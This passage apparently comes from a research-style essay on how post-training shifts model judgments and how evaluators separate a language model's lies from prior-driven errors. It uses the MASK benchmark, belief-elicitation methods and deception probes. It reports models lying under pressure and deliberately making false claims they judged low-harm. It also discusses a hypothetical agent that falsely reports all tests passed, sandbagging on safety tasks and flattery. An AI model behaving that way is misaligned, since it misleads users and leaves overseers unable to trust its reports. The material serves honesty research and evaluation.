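| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, formal texts labelled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| An unrelated question about topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

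Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers about the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, which came from different sources than the training articles, but it pushed the answers about the chats below chance. A probe could still separate the human and AI chats in these models about as well as in the base model (1.32 against 1.42), so the training had changed how the models used the information.

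Laubrock suspected that the models had learned to judge chats as if they were news. To check this, Laubrock trained a probe on the base model to recognise AI news and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated at .68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only .04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A classifier that counted words in the same news articles correlated at only .32 with the answers of the correctly trained models. Fine-tuning had apparently connected the answers to something the base model already represented, even where that representation was misleading.

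The experiment shows that a small training signal can set the direction of a judgment. It doesn't explain why the official fine-tuning of OLMo 2 lowered d' to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The 20,000 conversations alone had no such effect, perhaps because they were 2% of the original data and the training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

### Does post-training change only style?

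According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge from its initial training, and post-training mainly teaches it a format and style for its answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this idea precise using the length of the program needed to get good performance out of a model. That program can take megabytes or even gigabytes for a base model, but less than a kilobyte is enough after post-training. This suggests that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach.

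Comparisons of hidden states partly support the hypothesis. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained truth probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to its post-trained version. On six sets of statements, these probes were within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on the post-trained version. But the direction for refusing requests did change. Adding the base model's refusal direction made the post-trained model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding its own made it refuse all of them.

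Laubrock's authorship results fit the claim that post-training adds little knowledge, because probes usually transferred between versions with little loss at the text's positions. But they don't fit the claim that only style changes, because post-training altered which answer the evidence favoured, and this change extended to the early layers. OLMo 2's new encoding of negation is a larger change because the represented content changed too.

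Evidence from a different bias also suggests that post-training can change a model's judgments by redirecting mechanisms it already has. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Most of the base models already did this in plain text, but in a chat format they seldom answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to give up. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without such suggestions, the Llama 3.1 8B base model gave in about as often in chat as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 conversations. They also compared two other models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made suggestions more influential. They swapped only the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions of each model. These patterns determine how much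 each position draws on earlier ones. The swap moved the influence of a suggestion 61% to 73% of the way towards its level in the other version.

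## How can a prior-driven error be told apart from a lie?

A false answer is a lie only if the speaker believes something else and wants the listener to accept the falsehood. To test a model's honesty, evaluators therefore have to measure its beliefs as well as its answers. This is hard because they infer the beliefs from answers that an output prior can distort.

### Accuracy and honesty

A speaker is accurate if their beliefs match the facts, and honest if their statements match their beliefs. For a question with only two answers, this gives four cases.

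| What the speaker believes | Says something true | Says something false |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Honest and accurate | Lie |
| A falsehood | Lie that happens to be true | Honest mistake |

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) asks questions that invite popular misconceptions and checks whether the answers are true. It can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, because it doesn't measure what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out that developers have still treated such tests as measures of honesty. They note that larger models at first scored worse on TruthfulQA, because they repeated misconceptions more often, and that still larger models later scored better. Neither trend shows a change in honesty. A popular misconception is a plausible claim that an output prior may favour, and a model that knows more has more evidence against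 it.

Prior-driven errors are hard to place in the table because the verdict depends on how evaluators measure belief. When a model counts 29 letters and answers 30, a probe might show that its hidden states favour 29, which makes the answer look like a lie. But if evaluators ask again in neutral terms, the model will probably still say 30, so by that test the answer looks like an honest mistake.

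### How MASK looks for lies

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that this answer fits its answers to related questions. Their benchmark, MASK, contains 1,500 examples, and each concerns a proposition with a known truth value. The test works as follows:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, which creates a reason to make a false claim. It might ask for a press statement that would sound better with an invented figure.
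2. In separate prompts, ask a neutral question about the same proposition three times, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo.
3. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter and the three answers agree, ask two related questions. If any of the answers conflict, record that the model has no belief.
4. Have another language model extract the position taken in each reply, and compare the pressured statement with the belief.

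Of ten leading models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of examples) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of .87) but less honest (−.60).

The scoring may explain part of that fall. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, so evasive replies and examples where it has no stable belief both raise the score. Suppose two models each contradict half of their stable beliefs. The one with a stable belief in 60% of the examples scores 70%, and the one with a stable belief in 95% scores 52.5%. Ren and colleagues found that larger models' answers passed the consistency checks more often, so larger models had more examples that could be scored as lies.

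Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard based on 500 private examples, acknowledges this effect and reports that evasive replies and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of results. A model with the top score, about 96%, would have stated its belief under pressure in only 61% to 71% of the examples if its share of such results fell in that range.

Later scores vary widely. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's Code World Model scored about 45% and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Companies also use the benchmark in release decisions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, points out that Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above xAI's own threshold of 50%. xAI replied that the model was meant for coding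 and that the result was not a serious concern.

A newer model can be less honest than earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower score on MASK, an honesty test, than for any other Claude model since Mythos Preview. On factual questions without pressure, Mythos 5.1 did better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher. The lower MASK score came from cases where the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model recognised in its written reasoning that these claims were false, but judged them "low-harm" and made them anyway.

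The written reasoning is good evidence that an output prior did not cause these false statements. It is weaker evidence of an intention to deceive, because the model was told to write the text. Ren and colleagues chose scenarios for MASK in which someone could plausibly use the text to mislead people, rather than testing for intent in each example.

### Can an output prior distort the belief measure?

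Asking a question three times tests whether the answer is stable, but a strong prior also produces stable answers. A model that always says YES passes this check. The two related questions will expose it only if a consistent set of answers includes a NO, as with reverse-keyed items in a personality questionnaire. For numerical propositions, Ren and colleagues use no related questions, so a model that gives a familiar number three times counts as having a "belief" in that number.

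A prior can make an honest model look dishonest on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with what it says under pressure. Suppose a model tends to answer 30 when asked directly how many members a committee has, but writes the correct number, 29, in a long press statement that lists the members. MASK would record a belief of 30 and a statement of 29, and would count the difference as a lie. A prior can also hide a lie if it leads the model to give the same false answer to the neutral questions as it gives under pressure.

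The pressure prompts can introduce priors of their own. In about a fifth of the private examples, the model is asked to continue a partial draft that contains falsehoods. A program that predicts text will tend to continue such a draft with more falsehoods, whether or not it has any reason to deceive. Evaluators could estimate the size of this effect by asking for a continuation clearly labelled as an example of misinformation for a training course. If the false claims remain as likely as before, the original example is weak evidence of lying.

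Ren and colleagues compared their automatic lie labels with labels based on human readings of the replies for 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured role, whether its earlier statements had been truthful. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as clearly honest or dishonest. This supports the labels, but a model can recognise a mistake when it rereads its own text, so a later admission doesn't prove that it knew the statement was false when it wrote it.

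### Inferring belief from many answers

Evaluators can look for one belief that explains many different answers, so that they rely less on any single question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets.

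They then tried to predict all these outputs from one hidden number per case, z, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where β measures how strongly the decision depends on the belief, and α sets the threshold. Each way of asking has its own α and β, but z stays the same.

Suppose a model's belief that a patient has kidney disease is .4, and β is 2. When the prompt describes how bad each kind of error would be, α is 1.4 and the model recommends a test with probability .64. When the prompt describes the same choice as a bet, α is 0 and the probability falls to .31. The belief is the same in both cases, and only the threshold differs.

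For the most capable models, z estimated from one group of outputs ranked the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Smaller models were less predictable and often changed their threshold when the researchers reworded a choice without changing its payoffs. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. This supports measuring belief with direct questions, at least for capable models and questions of this kind.

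The method can separate a belief from a preference for betting or for a particular label, but not from a preference for plausible claims. If a familiar stereotype makes a model favour the claim that one party-game player is suspicious, that preference will affect all 16 outputs and become part of z. Whether the preference counts as a belief or a prior is then partly a matter of definition.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on more information than they report. In four medical tasks, the researchers asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability reflects everything relevant that the model has inferred, then also knowing its decision shouldn't improve predictions of whether the patient actually has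 the condition.

The decisions contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. For two of those last three models, the uncertainty range included zero.

A model's decisions may reflect information missing from its reports for reasons other than concealment. If a model tends to report round numbers such as 20% or 30%, its reports will lose detail that still affects its decisions. Random variation between conversations has the same effect, because the decision is then a second noisy reading of the same belief. Yamin and colleagues also warn that passing their test doesn't prove honesty, since a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and act consistently with the false reports.

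### How firmly does a model hold a belief?

A model may change its answer under pressure because it never held the belief firmly, not because it is lying. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

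They therefore also measured how well each model answered questions about related facts. Their score is

score = p(target) × [p(fact 1) × … × p(fact m)]^(1/m)

where each p is the share of attempts in which the model answered correctly. A model that always gets the target right, and gets three related facts right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, scores .71. If it gets two of the related facts right every time but the third only 10% of the time, it scores .46.

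Answers about high-scoring facts were harder to change. In a milder test with Qwen3, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the top 35% of facts and by 28.8% for the bottom 35%. Asking related questions is therefore a better check than repeating the same one. But even a well-supported belief can reasonably change when several other agents disagree, so a changed answer isn't evidence that the model was dishonest or lacked the belief.

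Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much evidence stands behind a prediction. Someone who starts with no preference and sees k heads in n coin tosses should expect heads next with probability

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of .50. One more head raises the first estimate to .60 but the second only to .51. The researchers call the prediction the belief's content, and they define the belief's weight as the number of new observations it counts for.

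To measure the weight, they gave models various records, added m new tosses and estimated how strongly the new prediction depended on the old evidence (a) and the new evidence (S):

weight = m × a / S

An ideal observer gives 64 earlier tosses a weight of 64. Across nine models, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the tosses and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67 in both cases.

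MASK's neutral questions measure what a model believes, but not how firmly. Ren and colleagues excluded pressure prompts that offered new evidence, but a weakly held belief may still change in response to a slight hint that nobody intended as evidence. Before calling the changed answer a lie, evaluators should test how easily the belief changes when the model has no reason to deceive.

### Do language models have beliefs at all?

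If language models have no beliefs, they can't lie in the ordinary sense, and there are good reasons to doubt that they have any. A model may make contradictory decisions when a choice is reworded, state probabilities that break the rules of probability, or act in ways that don't match its reports. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks, the models' probabilities were usually less consistent with one another than those of a simple statistical predictor.

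Smolin and Wilder reply that people show the same failings and still have beliefs. They draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, their results are evidence that capable models have beliefs about the cases they were given. But they accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that predicting a system's behaviour in this way is enough for it to have beliefs.

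Another approach, which Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) take in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, defines a belief as an internal representation that guides what the model does next. They measured how easily they could decode two rival answers, such as Paris and New York, from the hidden states of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B while the models reasoned about a question. Strengthening one answer's representation produced that answer in 67% to 85% of cases. This shows that the representations affect the answer, but a model may also represent "New York" strongly because it is about to write it, without holding it to be true.

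It is also unclear whose belief evaluators should measure. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. In the two models they examined, differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the reported probabilities. MASK measures belief in one conversation and elicits the pressured statement in another, so the model may have reached different conclusions in the two. Asking about the belief again within the pressured conversation would help, but the model might still answer in the role it had been given.

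An evaluator can use the distinction without settling the philosophical dispute, by checking whether a model reliably gives the right answer in some conditions and whether its false answers depend on what it stands to gain.

### Changing the incentive or the format

A model should lie less often when it no longer has anything to gain from lying. A prior-driven error should depend instead on the wording of the labels, the order of the options or how common each answer is. Evaluators can test both predictions by changing one feature of the prompt at a time.

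Suppose a coding agent, a model that can run programs as well as write them, runs 30 tests on a piece of software. One test fails, but the agent reports that 30 passed. It may have written 30 because that number is more common than 29, or because it expects the user to reject work with a failed test. Both explanations fit an extended version of the earlier sum:

log-odds of the false report = prior + incentive − evidence

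Suppose the evidence favours 29 by 2 nats, and the prior and the incentive together favour 30 by 3 nats. The agent then makes the false report 73% of the time, however the 3 nats are divided between prior and incentive. The evaluator can remove the incentive by telling the agent that the user will accept the work with one failure, and can remove the advantage of the familiar number by using 37 tests, of which 36 pass. The table gives the probability that the agent still reports that every test passed.

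| Cause of the error | Original | No incentive | No familiar number | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 3 nats | .73 | .73 | .12 | .12 |
| Incentive of 3 nats | .73 | .12 | .73 | .12 |
| 1.5 nats of each | .73 | .38 | .38 | .12 |

The evaluator needs all four conditions because making only one of the changes would give a misleading result if both causes were present. The last column shows how often the agent makes the mistake when neither cause is present.

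The agent may also be more likely to write "all tests passed" because the phrase is common in software reports. The evaluator could reduce this effect by showing the agent earlier reports with many failures. But the agent might also infer from those reports that users accept failures, which would change its incentive to lie. To separate the two effects, the evaluator could add a note that the user rejected every report containing a failure.

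Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used a similar control in their factual questions. In one condition the prompt made a false claim about the answer, while in another it mentioned a wrong answer only in passing, as in "Ankara is a city. What is the capital of Afghanistan?" If the second prompt also makes the model answer "Ankara", the word's appearance in the prompt is enough to explain the error.

Some experiments have changed the incentive. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the MASK scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Yamin and colleagues told models that their reported probabilities would be scored with a rule that rewards accuracy. The reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the same question was repeated, while Llama 4 Scout's changed more. These results show no sign that GPT-5 or DeepSeek R1 misreported strategically, but the tasks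 gave them no obvious reason to.

An evaluator could also change the stated purpose of a task to look for a difference that wouldn't show up in one set of answers. Suppose a model completes fewer coding tasks when the prompt presents them as safety research than when it presents the same tasks as ordinary product work. Task difficulty can't explain that gap, and if the model doesn't mention that it is doing worse work, the evaluator has a reason to look for a motive.

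### When these changes mislead

A trained habit of flattery can look like a lie. If developers reward a model for pleasing users, it may learn to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses. Its answers will then depend on the user, even if it has no aim in the conversation and gains nothing by agreeing. The habit may also persist when the evaluator says that the user wants honest criticism, which would make it look like an ordinary prior. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a model intends to deceive just because it gives different people different answers.

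Censorship poses the opposite problem. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. But if a neutral question produces the same falsehood every time, MASK will record it as the model's belief and count the model as honest. Offering a different incentive may not change the answer either, if training taught the model to give it whenever the topic comes up.

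Incentives can also affect honest mistakes. A model that learns that accuracy matters may reason for longer and stop giving the familiar answer. An evaluator would see the error disappear when the incentive changed and might wrongly call it a lie. Keeping the length of the reasoning constant, or preventing reasoning altogether, would reduce this problem.

A model that lies well may give the same false answer to neutral questions, after an honesty instruction and with every choice of labels. Researchers then can't tell from behaviour alone whether it is lying or mistaken, which is the main reason they look for signs of deception in hidden states.

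### What deception probes detect

The most direct method is to train a probe on true and false statements and flag any statement it classes as false. But the probe can't distinguish a lie from an error in which the prior outweighed the model's evidence. In both cases, the hidden states may favour the right answer while the model gives the wrong one.

Researchers can instead keep the statements the same and change the instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes trained on factual statements that follow a request to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, and concludes that they detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. This makes them better suited to separating lies from mistakes. However, the probes may have learned to recognise an instruction to act deceptively, which a model that lies on its own initiative wouldn't have received.

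Role-play makes it harder to tell an error from a lie. A model playing someone who believes that the Earth is flat will make false statements in character, without necessarily trying to mislead the user. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on personas with false beliefs and found that role-play could make the probes fail. It also points out that some probes called deception detectors are in effect trained to detect lies instead.

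High accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects intent either. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from non-deceptive ones. The probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% on models with more than 7 billion and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. The researchers also found between 20 and nearly 100 different directions that separated the two kinds of argument. With so many, a probe could be using differences in style or subject as well as any sign of intent.

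*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a test that comes closer to separating errors from lies. The researchers recorded a model's answers to exam questions, then put pressure on it to change them. They scored probes against whether the pressured answer matched the earlier one, not whether it was correct. A model that sincerely gives the same wrong answer twice therefore counts as honest. The earlier answers may still reflect a preference for an option letter, so evaluators would need to rotate the options before treating those answers as beliefs.

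The same researchers tested probes as monitors for agents that sabotage their tasks. They set each probe's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. On one large Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on another language model, Kimi K3.

A probe with a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary honest behaviour may flag more than 1% of honest mistakes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements: 20 lies, 200 honest mistakes and 780 correct statements. The probe catches 16 of the lies and flags 1% of the correct statements, which is about eight. If it also flags 1% of the mistakes, or two, then 62% of the statements it flags are lies. If it flags 30% of the mistakes, or 60, that share falls to 19%.

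Evaluators need to measure separately how often a lie-detection probe flags honest mistakes. They could build a test from errors that disappear when the labels or numbers change but remain when the incentives change. A probe that flags these errors as often as it flags lies is detecting a conflict between the model's evidence and its answer, whatever the cause.
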